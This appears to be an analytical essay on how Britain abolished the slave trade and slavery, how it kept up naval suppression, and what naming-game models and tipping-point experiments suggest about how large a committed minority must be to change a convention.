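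In their summary, Kaufmann and Pape say the Tory elite conceded abolition in 1807 to improve its standing, but in their own narrative a Whig-dominated coalition passed it. Governments under Pitt had also needed public goodwill for years, but the 1806 government was the first to want abolition and fully back it. Ministers' private letters would be the best evidence of their motives. Concern about petitions and Parliament's reputation would support Kaufmann and Pape's "saintly logroll" explanation, while a focus on right and wrong would suggest that ministers' own convictions explain more.

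Economic arguments may have helped too. Santin (2014) analysed the speeches of abolitionist members and found that the law passed once they made more use of economic arguments. But by then the government also supported them, so it is hard to say how much the economic arguments added.

### How emancipation passed in 1833

When the abolitionists turned to slavery itself in 1823, they were again badly outnumbered. Taylor (2020), in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, lists bankers, a government whip, a future admiral and senior ministers among the planters' supporters. That May, Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had taken over from Wilberforce in the Commons, proposed gradual emancipation. George Canning, the foreign secretary, persuaded the House to adopt two resolutions that promised progress but did not require any action. In 1824 the government ordered better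 treatment of enslaved people in Trinidad, under rules the planters had drafted.

The deadlock ended for reasons that had little to do with slavery. In 1829 the Tories split over political rights for Catholics. The Whigs took office late in 1830 and spent two years fighting to reform Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 abolished many "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies where a patron could choose the member, and gave seats to growing towns. The West India Interest lost dozens of allies as a result, and its core in the Commons fell to between twelve and nineteen members.

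The Act also gave Dissenters real electoral power. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 6 percent of adults by the mid-1830s, but Dissenters as a whole were an estimated 21 percent of the new electorate. Only about one man in seven could vote, and the Act favoured the urban middle class, where Dissenters were strong. Where historians can identify Dissenters' votes in 1830 and 1832, the margins for the Whigs ranged from 70–30 to 97–3.

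By then the national Anti-Slavery Society was in touch with 1,300 local societies, which raised money, held lectures and collected signatures. In 1831 younger campaigners who wanted immediate emancipation, including George Stephen, set up their own Agency Committee. During the 1832 election abolitionists asked candidates to promise to vote for abolition, and a campaign journal, *The Tourist*, published a national list of "pledged" and "irredeemable" candidates. Between 140 and 200 pledged candidates won seats. Taylor calls this the first House of Commons with a majority for abolishing slavery.

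In 1807 the abolitionist campaign offered ministers little more than moral credit. By 1833 it could also win or lose them votes. Committed abolitionists were still a minority, but an election had given them a majority in Parliament that they could work with, so their victory in 1833 is less surprising than the one in 1807.

Even so, the new government stalled. Ministers set a date for a bill only after Buxton threatened in April 1833 to introduce his own motion. In May the last great wave of petitions arrived, with nearly twice as many signatures as Britain had voters. More than 300 delegates from local societies marched to Downing Street.

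Nobody knows exactly how well members kept their pledges. In an unfinished working paper, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, Leon-Ablan (2024) uses seven votes on compensation and apprenticeship from June and July 1833. The abolitionists lost all seven, and the surviving lists name only the losing side. Of 77 pledged members from English and Welsh boroughs, 46 (60 percent) voted with the abolitionists at least once, compared with 26 percent of unpledged members. Some of the members not listed may have been away. The gap also does not prove that pledges changed anyone's vote, because members who already opposed slavery were probably more willing to make them.

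### The £20 million

Emancipation passed because Parliament paid the slave-owners. The government first offered them a loan of £15 million, then replaced it with a grant of £20 million. According to History Hit, the grant went to about 47,000 claimants, some of whom owned a few people and others thousands. The Act freed more than 800,000 people, according to Anson and Bennett (2022) in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*, so slave-owners received roughly £25 per person freed. The grant was well below the £33.6 million that the Anti-Slavery Society had estimated in 1825.

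Apprenticeship in effect compensated the owners a second time, with the labour of the people who had been enslaved. Ministers first wanted it to last twelve years, and abolitionists fought over its length almost to the end. The final limit was six years.

Most abolitionists, both leaders and ordinary members, opposed compensation because they denied that anyone could rightfully own a person. Working-class radicals objected to paying rich planters with poor people's taxes. Some of these radicals already accused the abolitionists of caring more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited workers in England.

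Parliament voted to compensate the slave owners anyway. Most members, including most Whigs, were men of property who did not want to set a precedent for taking it without payment. The government already paid people when it forced them to sell land. Buxton had conceded in 1823 that emancipation would involve some compensation, whatever his supporters thought of the principle. The prospect of payment also gave colonies such as Jamaica a reason not to break away from Britain before emancipation.

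Many slave owners had come to want compensation. By the 1820s few people in Britain would buy Caribbean property, and the law largely prevented owners from selling enslaved people from one colony to another. Compensation gave owners cash for an asset that was hard to sell, and Leon-Ablan calls it in effect a bailout. The Marquis of Chandos, chairman of the West India lobby, declared himself an abolitionist early in 1833 and later claimed compensation for 379 enslaved people in Jamaica.

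Many of the Saints' opponents, unlike the Saints themselves, could be won over with money, and in 1833 Parliament compensated slave owners for much of their loss. In 1807, by contrast, the slave merchants lost their trade and received nothing. Emancipation still overrode a commercial incentive, since owners would have kept their slaves if they could have done so safely and profitably.

Five years later the abolitionists used the payment to argue against apprenticeship. Owners were treating apprentices no better than slaves, so campaigners said the country had paid £20 million and been cheated. In March 1838 the leaders of both parties opposed a motion to end apprenticeship at once, but it lost by only 269 votes to 215. After another round of petitions and public meetings, the government gave in because ministers could see that support for the abolitionists was growing, and apprenticeship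 ended that August.

### Revolts by enslaved people

This account has so far focused almost entirely on Britain, which some historians consider its main fault. Enslaved people resisted constantly, and a few of their revolts were enormous. The revolution that began in Saint-Domingue in 1791 destroyed the richest slave colony in the Americas. About 60,000 people rose up in Jamaica in the Christmas Rebellion of 1831–32.

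The effect of the Saint-Domingue revolt on the 1807 vote is hard to determine. A reference entry from EBSCO says the revolt convinced many in Parliament that ending the slave trade was in Britain's interest, and a colony that imports fewer captives may well be easier to control. But the revolt began sixteen years before the trade ended, and for most of that time it gave conservatives another reason to fear change. It still made ministers cautious in 1833, and King's Collections' *Emancipation* describes them as mindful of Haiti when they settled the terms of emancipation.

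The case for Jamaica is much stronger, because the revolt came less than two years before the Act. Taylor argues that it made ministers fear losing the Caribbean to civil war unless they freed the slaves. The revolt also led the planters' militias to kill hundreds of black people, burn Methodist and Baptist chapels and try to court-martial two missionaries, which enraged Dissenters.

Leon-Ablan proposes that revolts also changed the owners' calculations. They destroyed property and raised the cost of security, which made slaves in rebellious colonies less valuable and compensation more attractive. To test this, he used compensation records to count how many residents of 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales owned people in colonies that had large revolts between 1823 and 1832. Members for constituencies with more of these owners were more likely to side with the abolitionists in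 the seven votes of 1833. Doubling the number of these owners was associated with an increase of about nine percentage points in that likelihood. Across all the constituencies, he credits the revolts with between 37 and 43 votes.

Two checks support his finding. Constituencies with more affected owners were no more likely to elect pledged candidates, so they do not seem to have been abolitionist strongholds already. The pattern also holds within Jamaica, where the rebellion reached only the north-western parishes, and owners with slaves there account for a similar effect.

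But there are reasons for doubt. Only 89 of the 192 constituencies had a member on any of the abolitionist lists, so the revolts would have to explain nearly half of them. The comparison between colonies is also shaky. Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent had no large revolt in the period, and the paper finds no statistically significant effect for any of them. Yet the estimate for St Vincent is slightly larger than the one for Jamaica, and it is not significant only because its margin of error is wide. Slave prices fell after a Jamaican revolt in 1823–24, but the price series ends before the Christmas Rebellion.

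The choice of votes is a bigger problem. All seven concerned the terms of emancipation, and the abolitionists presumably wanted terms less generous to owners. An owner who had come to support emancipation for the money should have wanted his MP to vote with the government, against the abolitionists. The revolts may still have moved these MPs, but perhaps more by frightening or disgusting them than by threatening their constituents' investments. Letters from owners to their MPs in 1832 and 1833 could settle this, as could Jamaican slave prices after the rebellion.

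The revolts and the campaign also strengthened each other. News of debates in London reached people in the colonies, and before the 1823 rising in Demerara, part of what is now Guyana, a rumour spread that the king had ended slavery and the planters were hiding it. News of the revolt then reached London, and the planters' revenge won the abolitionists new supporters. It therefore makes little sense to divide the credit for emancipation between the revolts and the campaign.

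### The American Revolution, and whether abolition was inevitable

Many people in Britain disliked slavery long before 1787, but almost none of them acted against it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Brown focuses on explaining this gap between belief and action. He argues that people usually find ways to live with what troubles them, and he compares slavery with eating meat today.

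Brown's answer is the American Revolution. Slavery enriched nearly everyone in the empire except the enslaved, and few powerful people wanted to discuss it. When Britain and its colonies fell out in the 1770s, each side used slavery to shame the other. Americans blamed British slave merchants, and the British blamed American slaveholders. Antislavery became a source of moral prestige, the "capital" in the title of Brown's book. Brown thinks the Revolution made an organised movement possible, though he does not claim that it caused one.

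Prestige also mattered to the campaigners. Brown thinks that Clarkson, then in his twenties, wanted to make a name for himself, and that nearly every abolitionist had some other purpose that mattered at least as much as slavery. He does not think this made them insincere. If he is right, the campaigners were not a committed minority that wanted only one thing, although the Saints could still vote the same way every time despite mixed motives.

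Brown's account fits well with Kaufmann and Pape's "saintly logroll". Brown explains how antislavery became valuable to politicians, and Kaufmann and Pape explain how politicians used it. The two accounts differ most on religion, because in Kaufmann and Pape's, Britain's defeat in America mattered mainly as a sign of God's anger. Private diaries and letters from the 1780s could show whether that was the first concern for particular people.

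Other explanations are economic. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) argues that industrial growth gave power to groups with distinct values and little stake in slavery, and supports this with petition data. *Beyond and against capitalism* (Stamatov, 2014) disputes the broader idea that capitalism produced abolitionism. Industrialists in France and Catalonia supported slavery, and not one British slave merchant joined the abolitionists. Industrial growth may have given Britain people who were free to act against slavery, but something else must have motivated them to do so.

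Brown goes further and argues that abolition was not inevitable. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice nonprofit, that the changes of the nineteenth century were very unlikely given conditions in the eighteenth. Slavery was profitable, and he knows of no slave-trading or slaveholding society that simply decided to stop. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but admits that nobody can prove this either way.

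The timing of the British victories owed a lot to luck. If Pitt had lived a few more years, or if Grenville's government had fallen over Catholic rights a few months earlier, there might have been no Act in 1807. But luck in when abolition passed is weaker evidence than luck in whether it passed at all. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that studies how to help animals, also thinks abolition would not have come in 1807 without an organised movement, but it expects the movement would have won within a comparable period even if sugar had been more valuable. That is plausible once a movement existed, because abolition had come close in 1792 and the campaign outlasted every defeat. Brown's argument is strongest for the earlier step of forming a movement.

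Other countries are the best available comparison, though an imperfect one. Brown says no other country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or power. The Netherlands and Portugal fit this fairly well. France does not, because it abolished slavery in 1794, thirteen years before Britain abolished even the slave trade. But France acted during a revolution and a slave revolt, and Napoleon restored slavery eight years later.

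## How Britain kept up the campaign when rivals did not follow

The Act of 1807 bound only British subjects. At first this mattered little, because Britain was at war with nearly all the other slave-trading nations and its navy would have attacked their ships anyway. When peace came, foreign merchants could buy captives on the African coast without British competition, and planters in Cuba and Brazil could import enslaved workers when British planters could not.

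Most other governments agreed in principle to end the trade, as Britain had. Kaufmann and Pape list the United States (1808), France (1815), Spain and Portugal (1817) and Brazil (1826), but none of these countries accepted terms that would have kept slavers from using their flags.

### Changing flags

In 1817 an English court ruled, in the case of the ship *Le Louis*, that the navy had no right to search foreign ships in peacetime. Britain therefore needed a separate treaty with each maritime country that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* (2012), an article on the campaign against the Brazilian slave trade, describes how little some of these treaties allowed. Portugal permitted searches only north of the equator, which protected the southern routes to Brazil. Captured ships went before courts with one judge from each country,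 and a slaver's chance of acquittal depended on the judge's nationality.

Slavers needed only one flag that protected them from British searches, so they switched flags or forged their papers whenever Britain signed a new treaty. The American flag was especially useful because the United States refused to allow mutual searches of ships until 1862. France accepted them in 1831, but British seizures of French ships caused so much anger there that the two countries suspended the agreement in 1845.

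Kaufmann and Pape report that an average of 525,000 captives a decade crossed the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850, and say the trade continued almost unabated. That is too strong for the period as a whole, since the figure is about a third below the 771,000 of the 1790s. Their numbers allow a rough estimate of leakage:

leakage = (trade after abolition − foreign trade before it) ÷ British trade before it

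In the 1790s, British ships carried roughly 400,000 captives, about 52 percent of the total, and foreign ships carried the other 370,000. If nobody had replaced the British, about 370,000 a decade would have remained. The actual average was 155,000 higher, so rivals took over about 39 percent of what Britain gave up, a share known as leakage. By the late 1840s, West Africa was exporting more than 78,000 people a year. At that rate, leakage was about 100 percent, meaning the trade was as large as if Britain had never left it.

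This calculation attributes all growth in the foreign trade to Britain's withdrawal. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because Europeans were buying more sugar and coffee. But the United States stopped legal imports in 1808, which should have reduced the trade. The later figures may also include people who died at sea, while the figure for the 1790s counts only arrivals.

Britons were involved in some of the slave trade that escaped Britain's ban. Kaufmann and Pape note that British subjects went on trading under other flags and that slavers fitted out in British ports. A review in New Left Review of Richard Huzzey's *Freedom Burning*, a history of Victorian anti-slavery, adds that British merchants sold textiles and other manufactures to Cuban and Brazilian slave traders.

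### The West Africa Squadron

The West Africa Squadron was the navy's main force against the slavers. Before 1835 Britain kept fewer than ten ships on anti-slavery patrol off West Africa. The number rose to about fifteen between 1835 and 1843, and to about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s.

*The long campaign* (2025), by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses new archival data to trace how the patrols grew, how much they reduced the trade and why Britain kept paying for them. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises the findings. At the peak, in the late 1840s and early 1850s, more than 14 percent of the navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. David Eltis, whom Lester quotes in an essay on a proposed memorial to the squadron, gives similar figures of about 15 percent of warships in commission in the mid-1840s and nearly 10 percent of the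 navy's men. Supporters of the memorial have claimed that the squadron took half the naval budget and 2 percent of national income, but Lester points out that the 2 percent is Kaufmann and Pape's total for abolition as a whole.

The patrols captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. New Left Review gives 486 ships carrying 145,000 people for 1831–65. The first ship count is probably so much higher because it includes many empty vessels, which the navy could increasingly seize if they were equipped for slaving.

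Gwee and Tan conclude that the patrols were at best modestly successful at reducing the trade. The navy intercepted roughly 7 percent of the captives shipped between 1808 and 1865, and about two million still reached the Americas. The naval historian Christopher Lloyd estimated that the patrols stopped about 10 percent of the traffic. Losses on that scale work like a tax, because a slave trader who loses one voyage in ten charges more for the captives he delivers. Planters keep buying as long as their crops cover the price.

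Not everyone the navy rescued was fully free afterward. It handed some of them to the Spanish or Brazilian authorities, who treated them as a kind of state property. New Left Review describes their position in Cuba and Brazil as little better than slavery.

Abolitionists could see that the patrols were failing. In 1838 Thomas Fowell Buxton estimated that Africa was losing about 400,000 people a year to the Atlantic slave trade, including those who died of disease. This was twice as many as fifty years earlier. He wanted Britain to develop farming and other trade in Africa, so that local rulers would have less reason to sell captives. The government sent an expedition up the Niger in 1841 to try this, but fever killed many of its members and its model farm failed.

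### British deaths

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died suppressing the slave trade, while Full Fact's *Royal Navy sailors died while preventing the slave trade* puts the number at around 2,000. The higher estimate includes sailors in the Caribbean and South American squadrons, soldiers in West African garrisons, members of inland expeditions and officials at the court in Sierra Leone, while Full Fact counted only the West Africa Squadron between 1825 and 1865. Full Fact combined totals of about 1,400 deaths for 1825–45 and 1,587 for 1830–65, allowing for the overlap.

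*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* misreads Kaufmann and Pape when it cites them for a loss of around 5,000 "seamen". The lower figure is better for the squadron. The higher one may be right for the whole campaign, but it is harder to check because Kaufmann and Pape do not break it down.

Most of the sailors who died were killed by disease, at a rate of about 58 per 1,000 a year between 1825 and 1845. In 1829, more than 200 men died in a squadron of fewer than 1,000. No good evidence supports claims that 17,000 or more died.

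### Why governments persisted

Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to electoral pressure. In the general elections from 1835 to 1857, the two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. If enough Dissenters changed sides or stayed at home, the government could fall. People who disliked the cost of the campaign rarely organised against it, so ministers of both parties found it safest to continue.

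In 1841, Viscount Melbourne's Whig government proposed cutting the duties on foreign sugar. Many Dissenters favoured free trade, but the debate was almost entirely about the slave trade. Thirty-three Whig MPs deserted the government, and it fell.

The campaign also gained a permanent place in the government. The Foreign Office set up a Slave Trade Department in 1821, which gave anti-slavery societies officials to lobby and made the work routine. James Stephen, a committed abolitionist, held senior posts in the Colonial Office until 1847. The navy was less keen, and in 1849–50 senior admirals were still complaining that the squadron took ships from more important work.

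National prestige mattered too, because Britain had pressed other countries about the slave trade for so long that giving up would have been humiliating. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that the lack of foreign help may even have strengthened Britain's resolve. When countries share a burden, each worries about doing more than its share, but a country acting alone can take pride in setting an example. One case cannot establish this, and Britain spent decades trying to get other countries to join.

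British planters had a selfish reason to want the campaign to continue, since they had lost their supply of captives and their rivals had not. But by the late 1830s they had little political influence, and most other people in Britain would have paid more for sugar if Cuba and Brazil ran short of labour.

The electoral explanation is weaker for the patrols. The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society, the main abolitionist organisation of the 1840s, had many Quaker members and opposed the use of warships. Dissenters certainly wanted the government to act against slavery, but it is much less clear that they would have voted against a government for bringing the squadron home.

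Ministers' own beliefs probably explain part of the difference. Lord Palmerston ran foreign policy for most of the 1830s and was later Prime Minister. In a thesis on Palmerston and anti-slavery, McGregor finds that public opinion had a limited effect on him. Palmerston acted from moral duty and sincere humanitarian feeling, and called suppression of the slave trade the proudest achievement of his life. He also thought it served Britain's economic and imperial interests.

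### Cheap sugar in 1846

The abolitionists lost badly once, in 1846, when Parliament voted to phase out the extra duty on foreign sugar. They had delayed this for five years with the help of their old enemies, the West Indian planters, who wanted protection from competition. But in 1846 they faced a mass campaign for free trade, and voters could easily understand the benefit of cheaper sugar. It was an everyday purchase, and working people were struggling with the cost of food.

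The vote let Cuban and Brazilian planters sell far more sugar in Britain, so they grew more and bought more captives. British shoppers were now helping to finance the slave trade while their government paid for warships to obstruct it. Kaufmann and Pape give the growth in sugar sales as the main reason why the number of captives shipped from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year.

Historians disagree about whether abolitionism lost. *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010) describes the dispute over slave-grown sugar as a conflict between two kinds of anti-slavery thinking. Optimists expected free labour to win in open competition. Others thought slavery might well be profitable and that the punishment for it would come from outside the market. The two groups had worked together until emancipation because they had no need to settle the question. When the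 West Indies declined after protection ended, the optimists had to revise their theory.

Free traders also attacked the abolitionists for inconsistency. Abolitionists wanted to tax slave-grown sugar, but few asked for a tax on slave-grown cotton from the American South, on which Britain's largest export industry depended. New Left Review regards this as the real incoherence in their position. Campaigners who needed votes knew that taxing cotton would have threatened factories and jobs all over northern England.

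The same review suggests that politicians chose cheap sugar and offered more gunboats as compensation. The dates only partly support this. The patrols were largest after 1846, but the number of ships off West Africa had already doubled in 1844.

### The vote to keep the patrols

In March 1850 William Hutt, an MP who had led a parliamentary inquiry into the patrols, proposed ending them. The Commons refused. Two months later it voted on the sugar duties again, and *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* compares the choices of the 331 MPs who took part in both votes:

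| | For the patrols | Against the patrols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For free trade in sugar | 155 | 44 |
| For protecting colonial sugar | 45 | 87 |

Anyone who wanted to fight slavery by every available means should have supported both protection for colonial sugar and the squadron's patrols, but only 45 MPs did. Two-thirds of those who voted for protection also voted to bring the squadron home. The largest group, nearly half of the total, followed the government on both questions, which looks like party loyalty.

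Gwee and Tan also studied votes on ending the patrols, and found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, best explained support for the patrols. This is good evidence against the idea that MPs were protecting economic interests, but weaker evidence of what they privately believed. Party and principle overlapped, and an MP with no strong feelings about the slave trade could vote for the patrols because his constituents felt strongly. The result also depends on how well one can measure the ideology of politicians who died more than a century ago.

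### Brazil's law of 1850

By the middle of the century nearly 80 percent of transatlantic slave voyages sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags, so the trade could not end without Brazil. Britain had made a ban one of its conditions for recognising Brazil's independence. Brazil outlawed the trade in 1831, but hardly anyone enforced the law, and imports boomed later that decade.

In 1845, when Brazil moved to withdraw from its treaty with Britain, Parliament passed the Aberdeen Act, which let the navy seize Brazilian slave ships without Brazil's consent. In June 1850 the navy entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and even sent men inland in pursuit. That September Brazil passed a new law against the trade, and this time enforced it. Sullivan's *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* dates the effective end of the Brazilian trade to 1853.

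*Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* attributes the end of Brazil's slave trade largely to changes within Brazil, where the state had grown stronger and the elite had come to see its interests differently. The paper disputes the historian Niall Ferguson's simpler account, in which Britain sent a gunboat and Brazil obeyed. It objects that Brazil already had a law against the trade, and that Ferguson's account therefore doesn't explain why a ban worked in the 1850s and not in the 1830s. For most of the 1830s, regents governed on behalf of a child emperor and faced revolts in several provinces, so they could not police a long coast against the country's richest merchants.

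The objection is right about enforcement, since British warships could not arrest the people who bought captives on land. They had also been seizing Brazilian ships under the Aberdeen Act for five years while the trade grew. But Brazil had ignored its own law for nineteen years and then passed a new one three months after the raids, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The raids probably forced the government to act, and by then it was able to enforce its decision.

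How much credit Britain deserves for ending the slave trade depends on how one counts the Brazilian and Cuban bans. Kaufmann and Pape treat both bans as products of British coercion, and attribute the end of about 80 percent of the trade to direct British efforts. Eltis thought naval suppression did very little, and that the British squadron became effective after 1850 only because Brazil and then Cuba withdrew from the trade.

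Cuba kept importing slaves the longest, partly because the United States opposed British enforcement. When Britain began to act against slavers in Cuban waters in 1858, the American reaction was so hostile that ministers feared the United States would seize the island, and the navy withdrew. In 1862, with the slaveholding South in rebellion, the American government agreed to mutual searches of suspected slave ships. The American flag, which had been the most useful one for slavers, no longer protected them from British searches, and Cuba banned further imports five years later.

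## Experiments and models on how small groups change larger ones

Researchers use computer models and games with volunteers to test how large a committed group must be to prevail. They can vary the group's size, which is impossible with a historical case such as Parliament's abolition of the slave trade in 1807. The group must make up about 10 percent of the population in the best-known model and about 25 percent in the best-known experiment. Both thresholds depend heavily on the rules of the model or game.

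### The naming game

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models a population in which everyone holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker voices an opinion to a randomly chosen listener, picking one at random if the speaker holds both. If the listener already holds that opinion, both drop any other. Otherwise, the listener adds it. Committed members all hold A and never change, and everyone else starts with B.

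Suppose Ann is committed to A, and Ben, Cat and Dan start with B:

| Conversation | Ben | Cat | Dan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | B | B | B |
| Ann says A to Ben | A and B | B | B |
| Ben says A to Cat | A and B | A and B | B |
| Dan says B to Cat | A and B | B | B |
| Ann says A to Ben | A | B | B |

Ben changed sides because he heard A twice before anyone reminded him of B. Cat wavered but returned to B after one remark from Dan. In a population of 100 with 10 committed members, the first person to waver is about nine times as likely to return to B as to switch to A. But people who waver also voice A half the time, so each of them makes others more likely to hear A twice.

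Let *a*, *b* and *m* be the shares of the population who are uncommitted and hold A, B and both, and let *p* be the committed share. In a very large population, the shares change like this:

d*a*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *am* + 1.5*pm*

d*b*/d*t* = −*ab* + *m*² + *bm* − *pb*

The last term in each line is the effect of the committed members, who turn B-holders into waverers at the rate *pb* and win waverers over to A at the rate 1.5*pm*. The extra 0.5*pm* comes from waverers who happen to voice A to a committed member and settle on it because the two agree.

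With 5 percent of people committed to A, the equations settle into a stable state where about 89 percent still hold only B, 5 or 6 percent waver between the two, and 1 percent have converted to A. Above a threshold of 9.8 percent, that state disappears and everyone ends up with A. The change is abrupt, because just below the threshold about 65 percent of the population still hold only B.

In a finite population, the committed group always wins eventually, even if only by chance. If the group is below the threshold, the waiting time grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, doubling the population adds only a fixed amount of time.

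In a press release from his university, RPI's *Minority Rules* (2011), Boleslaw Szymanski, one of the paper's authors, suggested that the revolutions then under way in Tunisia and Egypt showed a similar process. The paper is more careful. It recommends the model for situations where people lose little by changing their opinion, whereas people who joined the protests in Cairo risked prison or death.

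### Centola's experiment

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested the idea on people. They recruited 194 volunteers online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired group members at random and showed them a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Players gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018, *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*). They saw only their partner's answer and did not know how big the group was. Even so, every group quickly settled on one name.

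Then some players who were secretly working for the researchers began entering a different name, and kept entering it whatever happened. In five groups they made up at most 21 percent of the members, and all five attempts failed. On average, 6 percent of the other players in those groups were using the new name at the end. In the remaining five groups the minority was between 25 and 31 percent, and all five succeeded, winning over at least 72 percent of the others. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the minority that failed.

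Ten groups is a small sample. The researchers tested no minority between 21 and 25 percent, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that gap. They also warn that 25 percent is not a universal value. The confederates were committed only in that they followed instructions. They gave up nothing by holding out, whereas a real campaigner can get tired, lose friends or change her mind.

In *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) let minority members change their minds. They put 456 Chinese students into 16 groups and asked for their opinions on political questions, such as what caused the trade war between the United States and China. The students answered on a scale from 1 to 99, saw five other people's answers, and revised their own three times. In each group, the researchers picked out seven members, about a quarter of the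 group, who had similar, unusual views. The two sides moved towards each other, but the minority generally moved further.

The experiment lasted only three rounds, and participants earned nothing by agreeing, but it suggests that Centola's minorities succeeded in large part because they could not give in. Wu and colleagues partly made up for dissenters' ability to give in by showing them more of one another's answers, which helped them hold out and drew the majority closer to their view. Local anti-slavery societies may have done something similar for abolitionists who would otherwise have been alone in their towns.

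### Why the thresholds differ

Much of the gap between 10 and 25 percent comes from different assumptions about memory. In the naming game, a person who hears A twice in a row forgets B completely. Centola and colleagues instead assume that people use whichever name they have encountered most often in recent rounds, and their players behaved as if they remembered about twelve rounds.

If everyone outside the minority still uses the old name and the minority is 25 percent of the group, a player has about a 1.4 percent chance of having met the new name in at least seven of the last twelve rounds. With a minority of 15 percent, the chance is only about 0.07 percent. The few players who switch then expose others to the new name, so a small early advantage grows. In Centola and colleagues' simulations, the threshold for the minority's size is a little over 10 percent of the group when people remember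 four rounds, 24 percent when they remember twelve and 40 percent when they remember a hundred.

*The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of this research, reports naming-game thresholds from 10 to 40 percent when people vary in how committed they are to their views.

Other changes to the rules can make the threshold almost meaningless. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed members who move around a network while everyone else stays put and copies the majority of their neighbours. In many versions the committed members always won if the simulation ran long enough, so the main question became how long it took. Movement shortened that time more than anything else did. In the model, nobody can punish people who adopt the new convention or order them to stop.

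The size of the minority needed also depends on which convention it is trying to replace. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of AI language models, usually 24 per group, play a version of the naming game. The groups tended to settle on some names more than others, even when individual models showed no initial preference, and it took a larger minority to displace a favoured name. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found an extreme case in a population of DeepSeek models. A committed group of 3 percent could switch everyone from one word to another, but switching them back took more than 63 percent, even though both words earned the same points. If the threshold can vary this much without money at stake, there is little reason to expect it to be stable when commercial incentives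 are involved.

### Paying some members to keep the old convention

Players in these games gain by agreeing, and none of them profits from the old name, whereas a slave merchant had a large stake in which side won.

A person who earns enough from the old convention behaves much like someone committed to it. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) extended the naming game to include committed members on both sides. A few defenders make surprisingly little difference. In a simulated network of 200 people with 10 percent committed to each side, the original majority survived, but raising the challengers to 12.5 percent overturned it.

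Once defenders exceed about 16 percent, however, there is no tipping point, and extra challengers bring only gradual gains. Suppose 10 people in 100 are challengers committed to A, and 20 are defenders who earn their living from B. Without the defenders, the challengers would have converted everyone. With them, the model settles with about 60 of the other 70 people holding only B. If there are also 20 challengers, the two sides end up even, with about 23 uncommitted people on each and the rest wavering.

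In this model a defender never gives in, however lonely he becomes. Real beneficiaries have a price, and an experiment by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, helps to show how the price matters. They divided 1,020 participants into 54 groups, most of them with 20 members. In each round, players chose blue or green and paid a penalty if they failed to match their partner. At first everyone earned more by choosing blue. As the game went on, one player after another began to earn more from green, until blue was bad for all of them. Andreoni and colleagues calculated how many people had to switch before the rest would gain by following:

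tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of changing ÷ penalty for being out of step)

The prediction was that groups would change if this threshold was below about 35 percent and stay stuck if it was higher. This was right for about 96 percent of the groups. When players could set the penalties themselves, they set them too high and kept a norm that was hurting them all.

The experiment covers changes that eventually benefit everyone, but the formula also works when the benefit is negative. In a hypothetical trade with 100 members, being completely out of step costs a member $10, and a new practice is worth $3 more than the old one. The threshold is 35 percent, so if 35 committed members adopt the new practice, the other 65 follow.

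Now suppose a customer pays 40 of those 65 members $9 each to keep the old practice. Changing would cost them $6 on balance, and their threshold rises to 80 percent. The 25 unpaid members still follow the committed ones, but that brings the total only to 60, so the paid members don't change. If the customer pays only 20 members, the total reaches 80 and the paid members change too. If he pays more than $13 each, they hold out even when everyone else has changed. The committed group has 35 members in every case, so the different results come from how many people profit from the old practice, and how much.

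A law fining the 40 members might break the deadlock in this example, as might buying them out, which Parliament did with the slave-owners in 1833. Mittal, González-Novo López and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted incentives for social tipping in heterogeneous networked populations*, model a related approach, in which policymakers pay selected people to start a change. They point out that earlier research tended to overlook what such schemes cost, how quickly they work and who gains or loses.

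Centola and colleagues provide evidence that payment is not always a serious obstacle to change. In one set of simulations, a committed minority could still get others to adopt a new name even when the old one was worth twice as much. But players earned the higher amount only when they matched a partner, so the old name became worthless as others abandoned it.

In many businesses, firms that give up a practice lose customers to competitors that continue it, an effect called leakage. When British planters stopped buying captives, Cuban planters gained customers rather than feeling out of step. A committed minority that persuades half of such an industry therefore gives the other half a reason to expand. Competition between AI developers may also work like this.

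Coordination games are a better guide to parts of business where firms gain by agreeing. Xie and colleagues give the example of William Sellers, who used his connections to persuade American manufacturers to adopt his standard for screws. A shared method of testing AI models might spread similarly, at least if it cost little. According to *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021), when the new behaviour is expensive, the same intervention can tip a population into adopting it, do almost nothing or provoke a backlash, depending partly on how much people care about fairness.

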